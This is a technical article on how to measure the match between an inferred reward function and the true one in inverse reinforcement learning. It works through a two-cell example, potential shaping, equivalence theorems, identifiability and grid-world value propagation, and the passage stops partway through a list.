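# Measuring how well an inferred reward function matches the true one

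## Reward functions, value and the problem of checking an inferred reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. After every step the program receives a number, the reward, and the rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. This rule defines the task, so the same program learns to do something else if the rule changes. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rule for chess is short, giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Few people could write such a short rule for cleaning a table or merging politely onto a busy motorway.

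Inverse reinforcement learning and related methods try to fill that gap by inferring a reward function from what people do, or from which of two outcomes they prefer. The inferred reward may be wrong. To find out how wrong, an evaluator compares it with the true reward, the function that generated the behaviour or defines the task. The obvious measure, the difference between the two functions at every point, can be large when the error is harmless and small when it is disastrous, so researchers have spent several years designing better measures.

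### A world with two cells

Almost all of this work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken by the agent (whatever is doing the acting). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

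Most of what follows can be illustrated with a world of two cells, A and B. The agent starts in either cell with equal probability and has two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for arriving in A. Staying in a cell counts as arriving there again, so an agent that stays in B collects 1 at every step. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state, and this world has only four: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B.

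A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, which is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. An agent that starts in A, switches, and then stays in B forever earns a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state. With two cells and two actions, there are four policies that never randomise, and their value functions can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic.

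| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average over starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and remain there | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always stay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always switch | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Go to A and remain there | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the policy ordering, the ranking of policies by expected return. The optimal policy is the one at the top, and its value function is the optimal value function. Larger worlds have far too many policies to list, so algorithms find the optimal values through the Bellman equation:

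V(s) = max over a of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. For cell A, staying gives 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and switching gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the value is 2, as in the table. An algorithm can find these values by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Starting from zero, the estimates for both cells go to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the error halves on each pass because γ is 0.5. Rawat and Rust note that this method gets very slow when γ is close to 1.

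*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists three common ways to write the reward: R(s) depends on the state alone, R(s, a) on the state and the action, and R(s, a, s′) on the whole transition. Averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states gives an R(s, a) under which each policy has the same value as before. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) warns that this average depends on the transition function, so the two rewards can give a policy different values if the transitions change. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving in B, and "switch" starts to fail half the time. Trying to switch out of A now earns 0.5 on average under the original reward, but the averaged version, calculated from the old transitions, still gives 1 for each attempt.

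### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, given the states and actions and usually some knowledge of the transitions. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that the problem is inverse because the data include states, actions and next states but never the rewards. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Kang shows that the two fields use the same model under the standard noise assumptions.

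Researchers have applied these methods to real problems. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early case in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Instead of using demonstrations, other methods show people two trajectories at a time, ask which is better, and fit a reward function under which the preferred trajectory tends to have the higher total reward.

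Behaviour never singles out one reward. In the two-cell world, an expert who always goes to B and stays there is acting optimally under a reward of 1 for arriving in B, a reward of 10 for arriving in B, or a reward of 1 for B and 0.9 for A. The same behaviour is optimal even under a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. More data of the same kind won't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

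A demonstrator who makes some mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none. Many methods assume that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. In cell A the two Q values are 1 and 2, so with β = 1 the demonstrator switches about 73% of the time. If the reward were ten times larger, the demonstrator would fail to switch only about once in 22,000 tries. An analyst who knows β can therefore tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 10 by counting mistakes, and can rule out the all-zero reward, which would make both actions equally likely.

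This still doesn't narrow the answer to a single reward. Kang sets out the exact result for a close relative of that noise model: two rewards of the form R(s, a) produce identical behaviour if and only if they differ by a term built from an arbitrary function of the state (a case of potential shaping, which the next section defines). Economists often remove this remaining freedom by fixing the payoff of one action in each state. In a classic study of bus engine replacement, that action is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies its payoff in advance. This is a sensible convention, but another analyst could fix something else and get quite different numbers. An inferred reward can therefore solve the inverse problem correctly and still look nothing like the true reward when their values are compared directly.

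### When there is a true reward to compare with

In ordinary use, there is no known true reward function to compare with the inferred one, because people infer rewards when they can't write them down. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write that comparison with a ground truth is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". In research environments, the true reward can be known because the designers wrote it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical example of a simulated walking robot whose designers built the reward by hand from terms for staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort.

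To benchmark a learning method, an experimenter takes an environment with a known reward, uses that reward to generate demonstrations or preference labels, gives the learning method only those, and compares the inferred reward with the known one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* for simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving. In one set of their experiments, they use the known reward instead of a human to label pairs of imagined trajectories. They score a learned reward by ranking 500 real trajectories with it and with the known reward, then measuring how well the two rankings agree.

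The same method works for language models. *IR³* (2026) describes experiments in which each of five existing reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers) serves in turn as the true reward function, and the aim is to reconstruct it from the change in a language model's behaviour. "True" here means only "chosen by the experimenter", so a reconstruction can match the reward model closely without matching what any user wants.

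For tasks with no known reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute reward function on a very large set of human data, then using it to judge methods given less or different data.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives three uses for comparing reward functions, including ranking learning methods without the result depending on the details of the experiment, and predicting where a method will fail. Gleave and colleagues describe a failure that ordinary testing misses. A user ranks three destinations, and the learned reward gets the best one right but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the correct destination in every test run, but when that destination becomes unreachable, it heads for the one the user likes least.

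The remaining use is theoretical: a researcher might prove that, given enough data, a method's inferred reward is within some distance of the true one. Such a theorem is useful only if a small distance means that using the inferred reward does little harm.

It matters a great deal whether an inferred reward matches a person's real motives when the aim is to learn what that person wants. Skalse and Abate observe that the match isn't fundamentally important when the aim is only to copy an expert, as long as the copying works.

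Current practice varies. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the learned reward against the true one for every state-action pair in a firefighting scenario and a road network, then checks whether the two give the same preferences. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) criticizes earlier work for not directly validating the inferred reward. It trains new agents on that reward and measures how much of the environment's own reward they earn. This test is useful but not very direct, because the score also depends on a second learning algorithm.

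### Five terms, with a number for each

To illustrate the terms, a reward function for the two-cell world could assign 1 to staying in a cell and 0 to switching. Its values for the four transitions (A to A, A to B, B to A, B to B) would be 1, 0, 0, 1. The true reward's values are 0, 1, 0, 1.

Pointwise error is any distance computed by subtracting one reward from the other on each transition. The differences here are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.5. This average weights all four transitions equally. The weighting an evaluator chooses for the transitions is called the coverage distribution, and a different one can give a different error.

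A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. It is zero only if every entry is zero, and it doubles when all the entries double. The most familiar norm, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the list of differences above, it equals √2, or about 1.41.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rewards rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by adding constants to the rewards or multiplying them by positive numbers. The correlation between the staying reward and the true reward is exactly 0. Gleave and colleagues convert correlation into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. The distance between these two rewards is about 0.71.

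A pseudometric is a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), but can be zero between two things that aren't identical. Pearson distance is a pseudometric, and it is 0 between the true reward and a copy with every entry doubled. This property suits rewards because a good measure should give zero to any difference that doesn't matter. The triangle inequality makes it possible to use a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true reward.

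Regret is the true return lost by following a policy chosen for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true one. It does not compare the reward values directly. An agent that optimises the staying reward never moves. The table of policies shows that it earns a true return of 1 on average, while the best possible is 2, so the regret is 1. Dividing this by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, which is 2, gives a normalised regret of 0.5.

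### Two candidates

Suppose two learning methods each return an inferred reward for the two-cell world. The "shaped copy" is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term. The "near miss" gives almost the same reward whatever the agent does.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped copy | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| A to B | 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | 0.55 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0.45 |

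An evaluator who can see all three columns has to decide which of the two candidates is safe to hand to an agent.

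## Why pointwise error misleads, and when two rewards are equivalent

The shaped copy is the safe candidate, but the near miss has the lower pointwise error. The shaped copy's entries are off by 0, 2, −4 and −2, which gives a root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 2.45. The near miss is off by 0.55 on every transition, so its error is 0.55. An evaluator who chose by this error would pick the near miss, and the agent would go to A and stay there, which is the worst policy available.

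The average return of each policy under the three rewards shows what went wrong.

| Policy | True reward | Shaped copy | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and remain there | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always stay | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Always switch | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Go to A and remain there | 0 | −2 | 1.1 |

Under the shaped copy, every policy's return drops by exactly 2, so the ranking stays the same. The near miss equals 0.55 minus a tenth of the true reward, and the minus sign reverses the ranking. Its returns range only from 0.9 to 1.1, but an agent that maximises return chooses the policy with the higher return however small the gap is.

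### Counterexamples to error and to correlation

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues give two general ways to construct rewards for which pointwise error is misleading. The first is to multiply a reward R by a positive constant c. This multiplies every policy's return by c, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the distance between R and cR grows without limit as c grows. Multiplying the two-cell reward by 1,000, for example, produces a root-mean-square error of about 706. The second is to compare εR with −εR for a tiny positive ε. These rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, but with ε = 0.001 the error between them is only 0.0014. If both cases are possible, no threshold on pointwise error can separate good rewards from bad ones.

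Researchers have made this mistake. Hong and colleagues (2023) used L2 distance to measure the distortion that wrong assumptions about a demonstrator cause in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object to that choice on the same grounds.

Correlation with the true reward is only a partial fix. It ignores scale and constant shifts, and it catches the near miss, which scores −1. But the shaped copy scores only 0.6 even though it ranks every policy correctly, and other harmless rewards score lower.

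The true reward gives the agent 1 for arriving in B. Another programmer might instead reward the agent for being in B at the start of a step, and give 2 rather than 1 to allow for the discount. On the transitions A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B, this second reward is 0, 0, 2 and 2. It adds 1 to the average return of every policy, so it does not change their ranking, but its correlation with the true reward over the four transitions is 0.

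The reward 0, −1, 4, 3 also ranks the policies correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is −0.24. Flipping all its signs gives 0, 1, −4, −3, which raises the correlation to +0.24 but reverses the ranking, so choosing between the two by correlation would select the wrong one.

### Why potential shaping is harmless

Potential shaping produces the shaped copy, the bookkeeping variant and the reward 0, −1, 4, 3 from the true reward. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′. The shaped copy uses Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, with γ = 0.5 as before.

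| Transition | Shaping term | True reward | Shaped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B to A | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 | −4 |
| B to B | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 | −1 |

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is a sum that collapses like a telescope. Over a trajectory of T steps, the shaping terms add this much to the return:

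[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded, the last one, which is multiplied by γᵀ, contributes nothing in the limit as T grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent doesn't choose its starting state. In the two-cell world, shaping subtracts 4 from the return of every trajectory that starts in B and nothing from those that start in A. Each start has probability one half, so the expected return in every row of the table drops by 2.

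Shaping also lowers the optimal value of each state by Φ(s). The shaped copy gives optimal values of 2 in A and −2 in B, while the true reward gives 2 in both. Comparing value functions directly therefore has the same weakness as comparing rewards.

A bonus that doesn't have this form can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer encourages the agent to go to B by adding 3 to the reward for moving from A to B, without any charge for moving back. The rewards become 0, 4, 0, 1. The best policy under these rewards is to move back and forth between the cells forever, collecting the bonus on every other step, and it earns half the true return of the policy that is best under the true reward. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that,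 without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any cycle so that going round in circles earns nothing extra.

As a converse, Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward that do not make a suboptimal policy look optimal in any environment. The shaping result is older than its name, and a version of it is due to Porteus in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

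### Scaling, constants and chance

Positive scaling multiplies all returns by the same number. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping. The potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

Adding a constant to every reward is no longer harmless when episodes can end. In a maze with γ = 0.5, an agent that gets 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else leaves as soon as it can. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, including the one that leaves, then leaving immediately gives 3, while staying forever gives 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so the agent never leaves. The leftover term in the telescoping sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), no longer vanishes, because the trajectory stops at a finite T that the agent can influence. For this reason, Skalse,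 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in every terminal state, which rules out a constant bonus for each step the agent stays in the episode.

Their paper also introduced next-state redistribution, which matters when actions have uncertain results. Two rewards differ by next-state redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the possible next states:

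E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

In the earlier example where "switch" fails half the time, an attempt to leave A earns 0.5 on average. A reward of −9 for success and 10 for failure also averages 0.5. No policy can control whether the switch succeeds, so every policy's expected return stays the same, even though the reward is now off by 10 on both transitions and seems to punish what the designer wanted. When an action has only one possible result, reward can't be shifted between outcomes in this way, but the rewards for impossible transitions can still take any value. An average error over every triple (s, a, s′), including the impossible ones, may therefore mostly reflect differences that don't affect expected return.

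These changes are harmless only under the conditions that define them. If somebody repairs the switch so that it always works, the redistributed reward gives −9 for every move from A to B, and an agent that starts in A stays there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this for any true reward and any two environments with different transition probabilities. For every state and action where the probabilities differ, we can choose any average reward in the second environment, and some reward will have those averages there while being equivalent to the true one in the first. Data from the first environment can't rule out such a reward if, like an expert's behaviour, they reveal the reward only up to redistribution.

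Potential shaping still preserves optimal policies when the transitions change, but not when the discount factor changes. The shaped copy was built for γ = 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 that optimises it gets 0 for remaining in A and −10 for remaining in B, and its best policy is to go to A and stay there. The best policy switches at γ = 0.75. Skalse and Abate find a similar sensitivity in inference, where a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

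### Four things "equivalent" can mean

Researchers use "equivalent" for several different relations between rewards, and a measure that suits one may be wrong for another.

| What the two rewards share | Changes that preserve it | Does the shaped copy share it with the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any that keep the same actions optimal in every state | Yes |
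| Optimal policies in every environment (with the same γ) | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Yes |
| Policy ordering in one environment | Potential shaping, positive scaling, next-state redistribution | Yes |
| Ranking of complete trajectories | Positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at all starting states, sometimes others | No |

Sharing optimal policies in one environment is a weak condition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise it exactly: a reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is some function ψ of the state for which

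E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. It can be anything, and the rewards for wrong actions can be as low as one likes. In the two-cell world, setting ψ to 2 in both cells allows the reward 0.9, 1, −2, 1. The best policy is still to go to B and remain there. But "always switch" now has a return of −1 and "go to A and remain there" has 0.35, while under the true reward "always switch" is the better of the two.

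This is no problem for an agent that finds the best policy and can always carry it out. But training often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. The rest of the ordering also matters when a route is blocked, as in the earlier example of the three destinations.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling, in any order. The shaping must use that environment's discount factor γ, and the redistribution must use its transition function. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

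One direction follows from the arithmetic above. Writing the return as a weighted sum helps show why nothing else works. Each transition gets a count of how often the policy makes it, with later occurrences given less weight by the usual discount. The policy's expected return is the sum of each transition's count times its reward. For the four transitions, "go to B and remain there" has counts of 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.5, and "always stay" has counts of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

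If two rewards rank all policies alike, including randomised ones, then after rescaling one of them, their difference must add the same total to every policy's return. The shaping term of the shaped copy adds 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −2 for the first policy and 0 − 2 = −2 for the second. These totals match because an agent that enters a cell must leave it on its next step (staying put counts as leaving and returning), so the counts balance. The theorem shows that only shaping terms and redistribution have this property.

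*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that, under the two standard models of a demonstrator who makes mistakes, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. A learner with the right model and unlimited data therefore recovers the right policy ordering, even if its pointwise error is very large.

The shaped copy ranks policies the same way as the true reward, but it can rank trajectories differently when they start in different cells. For example, a trajectory that stays in B forever has a true return of 2, and one that starts in A, stays there for one step, then moves to B and remains there has a true return of 1. Under the shaped copy, the returns are −2 and 1, so the preference flips. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies because no policy can choose its starting cell. But a person who watches both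 recordings and says which is better will disagree with the shaped copy, so an evaluator who scores rewards by agreement with such judgements will wrongly give it a lower score.

A correct ranking of trajectories also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of policies. Suppose three outcomes have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and a learned reward gives them 0, 9 and 10, which preserves their ranking. If the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the other two, the coin flip is worth 5 on average under both rewards. The middle outcome is worth 1 under the true reward but 9 under the learned one, so the learned reward favors the wrong choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that even error-free comparisons of trajectories are insufficient for finding optimal policies in environments with chance.

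### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy in full. If states are places on a map and transitions are arrows between them, Φ is the height of each place. Without discounting, the shaping term on an arrow is the height gained along it, so the total over a path depends only on where the path starts and ends. With discounting, the total also depends on the number of steps.

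Jenner and colleagues therefore call γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the gradient of Φ and treat the return as a line integral, the sum of a quantity along a path. They call a reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials, so a reward must be pure potential shaping if the agent's choices never affect the return.

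Vector calculus has a local test for this, the curl, which also works for rewards. Jenner and colleagues call two routes of two steps each a diamond if they have the same start and end. The curl is the discounted reward along one route minus that along the other. In the two-cell world, the routes B to A to B and B to B to B form one diamond.

| Reward | B to A to B | B to B to B | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|
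| Shaping term alone | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Shaped copy | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Near miss | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.1 |

The shaped copy has the same curl as the true reward, while the near miss has a curl of the opposite sign. Computing these curls takes a few additions and doesn't require knowing Φ. Jenner and colleagues prove that in worlds where any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later, two rewards whose curls agree on every diamond differ only by potential shaping. In other worlds, two rewards may differ by more than potential shaping even if their curls agree on every diamond.

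The calculus also strengthens the converse that Ng and colleagues proved. Their proof assumed that nothing is known about the transitions, so an agent in one corner of a grid might reach the opposite corner in a single step. A designer usually knows more. For example, they may be unsure where the walls are but certain that the agent can't jump between distant cells. Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping is still the only safe term to add, as long as the designer can't rule out that the agent has a separate action for reaching each possible next state.

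### When direct comparison is fair

Subtracting one reward from the other makes sense when the form of the reward, or the data, rules out shaping. Suppose both rewards must depend only on the current state. A shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then allowed only if it does not vary with the next state, so all cells reachable in one step from a given cell must have the same potential. In the two-cell world, the agent can reach both cells in one step from either one, so the potential is constant and shaping can only add a constant to the reward. Redistribution is also impossible, because it requires a reward that varies with the next state.

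The restriction is not always enough. For example, if an agent on a large grid coloured like a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring cell at every step, each move takes it from black to white or from white to black. A potential of 1 on black cells and 0 on white cells then changes the reward by −1 on black cells and by +γ on white cells. This change can't be detected from the agent's behaviour, because the agent alternates between the colours whatever it does.

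*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that an evaluator can run in advance. The evaluator writes each action's transition probabilities as a matrix, subtracts every other action's matrix from the first one's, and stacks the differences. If the rank of the stacked matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is one less than the number of states, the behavior of a single expert who acts with a known amount of randomness is enough to identify a state-only reward up to a constant. The two-cell world meets this condition, but the chessboard doesn't.

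Grid-world benchmarks often meet this condition. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) simulates a car park in which a robot watches cars to work out where the exit is. The true reward is 1 in the upper-right corner and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward has one adjustable number per cell, and a random action replaces the chosen one 30% of the time. If a car that drives into a wall stays where it is, the chessboard ambiguity disappears, and comparing the inferred and true rewards cell by cell is reasonable once both have the same mean and scale. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) uses the same car park to test a method that updates its estimate after every observed action.

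Even then, a perfect match is easier to interpret than a partial one. Suppose the grid is ten cells by ten and the inferred reward has a second, false exit in the opposite corner, also worth 1. The correlation between the two maps is still 0.70, but a car that starts nearer to the false exit will drive there, so about half the cars go to the wrong corner.

More experts can remove the ambiguity without any restriction to states. A single expert leaves one free number per state, the potential. Two experts who share a reward but live in different environments, or discount differently, each leave their own potential free, and an inferred reward has to fit both. Say that one expert in the two-cell world has γ = 0.5 and the other has γ = 0.9. A change to the reward goes unnoticed only if it is a shaping term for both, with potentials Φ and Ψ:

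- Staying in A requires −0.5Φ(A) = −0.1Ψ(A), so Ψ(A) = 5Φ(A), and in the same way Ψ(B) = 5Φ(B).
- Moving from A to B requires 0.5Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.9Ψ(B) − Ψ(A) = 4.5Φ(B) − 5Φ(A), so Φ(A) = Φ(B).

The potential must be constant, and the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant. The shaped copy fits the first expert perfectly, but under it the second expert would go to A.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that two experts can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, under a condition that is awkward to verify. Rolland and colleagues later turned that condition into a rank test. A matrix built from the two discount factors and the transition probabilities must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In practice, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank. They also show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features,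 fewer features make identification easier, and the constant can be recovered too if no combination of the features gives a constant reward.

In some environments, observing any number of experts isn't enough to identify the true reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. If a shopkeeper enjoys rain, the shop's stock orders won't reveal it, because no order makes rain more likely. An inferred reward can leave out this enjoyment and still predict every decision. Its pointwise error will be as large as the shopkeeper's enjoyment of rain, but that error is irrelevant to someone who only wants to run the shop.

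Preference data can determine the reward more precisely than demonstrations can. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that comparisons between short pieces of trajectory determine the reward exactly on every possible transition, including its scale, provided that people's mistakes follow a known formula and the data are unlimited. As with demonstrations, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the differences in reward. The result depends heavily on the exact formula, and with other kinds of error the information about size may be lost. An evaluator who generates the labels by that formula can therefore fairly compare rewards point by point, but this is much harder to justify when the labels come from real people.

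### Does equivalence ignore the speed of learning?

A theory in which potential shaping makes no difference seems odd, because people use shaping to make agents learn faster. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* itself reports that well-chosen potentials substantially reduce learning time.

A corridor example shows how large the effect can be. The agent gets 1 for reaching the far end and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. Until it first reaches the end, its rewards don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If the reward is shaped using the optimal value function as the potential (and 0 at the end itself), every step towards the end gives exactly 0, and every step away gives a negative number, about −0.12 for an agent five steps from the end. An agent that considers only its next reward would then walk straight to the end. Finding that potential amounts to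 solving the task, so designers use rough guesses such as the distance to the goal.

Wiewiora explained this speed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learning methods keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state, and after every step they move that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as a learner that uses the original reward but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s).

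We can check this in the two-cell world. One learner trains on the shaped copy, with all its estimates starting at 0. Its first move, from A to B, gives a reward of 3, so its error is 3. Another trains on the true reward, with estimates starting at 0 in A and 4 in B. For the same move, its reward of 1 plus the discounted estimate for B gives an error of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If each then stays in B, both errors are −1. The two learners also behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

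Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but a bad potential can slow it down. With Φ(B) = −400, the reward for moving from A to B is −199. An agent that tries this move once and rarely experiments again may stay in A for a very long time, even though the shaped reward is equivalent to the true one by the theorem of Skalse and Abate. The objection is therefore right about any agent with limited training, because equivalence concerns which policies are better, not how soon a particular learner will find them.

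That is still a poor reason to go back to pointwise error, which doesn't track learning speed either. The copy with Φ(B) = −400 has a huge error and slows learning, but the helpful potential in the corridor also adds error, and it speeds learning up. Speed also depends on the learner as well as the reward, since different initial estimates can cancel a potential's benefit or provide the same benefit without it. An evaluator who cares about training time can measure it directly by training the same learner from the same initial estimates on each reward.

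## How the layout of reward in a grid world determines value

In a grid world, an error in one cell's reward changes the value of every cell from which the agent might reach it. How much the values change depends on the arrangement of the errors as well as their size. Researchers test inverse reinforcement learning on grid worlds more than on anything else, so the arrangement of errors matters when interpreting many published results.

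### Value as smoothed reward

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the agent moves from cell s to cell s′ in one step. Let R be the list of expected rewards for the next step from each cell. A cell's value is this reward plus the discounted average value of the cells that come next:

V = R + γPV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

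V = (I − γP)⁻¹R = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

Each multiplication by P replaces a cell's number with an average over the cells one step ahead. The value map is therefore the reward map plus a series of copies of it, each fainter and more blurred than the last. In the two-cell world under "always switch", the expected next reward is 1 from A and 0 from B. The inverse matrix has 4/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 off it, so the values of A and B are 4/3 and 2/3, matching the earlier result.

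Researchers call (I − γP)⁻¹ the successor representation. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, use it as a model of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. For an agent wandering at random in an open room, the values in each column of the matrix peak at one location and fall off roughly symmetrically with distance. If there is a barrier, the values drop sharply across it.

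The remaining calculations use a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap round, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. At each step the agent moves to one of its four neighbouring cells at random, and the reward depends only on the cell where the step begins. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 in a single cell gives a value of 1.67 in that cell, 0.70 in each of its neighbours and 0.07 in the cell farthest away. The values of all 100 cells sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

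### Errors of the same size

Some reward patterns keep their shape when each cell's reward is replaced by the average of its neighbours' rewards. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the averaging matrix P, and one round of averaging multiplies it by its eigenvalue λ. Since n rounds multiply it by λⁿ, the values under discount factor γ are the pattern times 1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γλ).

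*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) builds agents on this formula. The agents describe the reward as a mixture of such patterns and multiply each pattern by its own constant to get the value of every action. When the goal moves, they only have to learn a new mixture. In a small maze where the goal moved every 250,000 steps, their return stayed close to the maximum, while two standard learners lost most of their return each time it moved. The comparison favored the new agents, which had either a complete map in advance or the exact identity of each cell.

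Three patterns on the wrapped grid show how much the constant can vary:

- A constant pattern doesn't change under averaging, so λ is 1 and the multiplier is 1/0.05 = 20.
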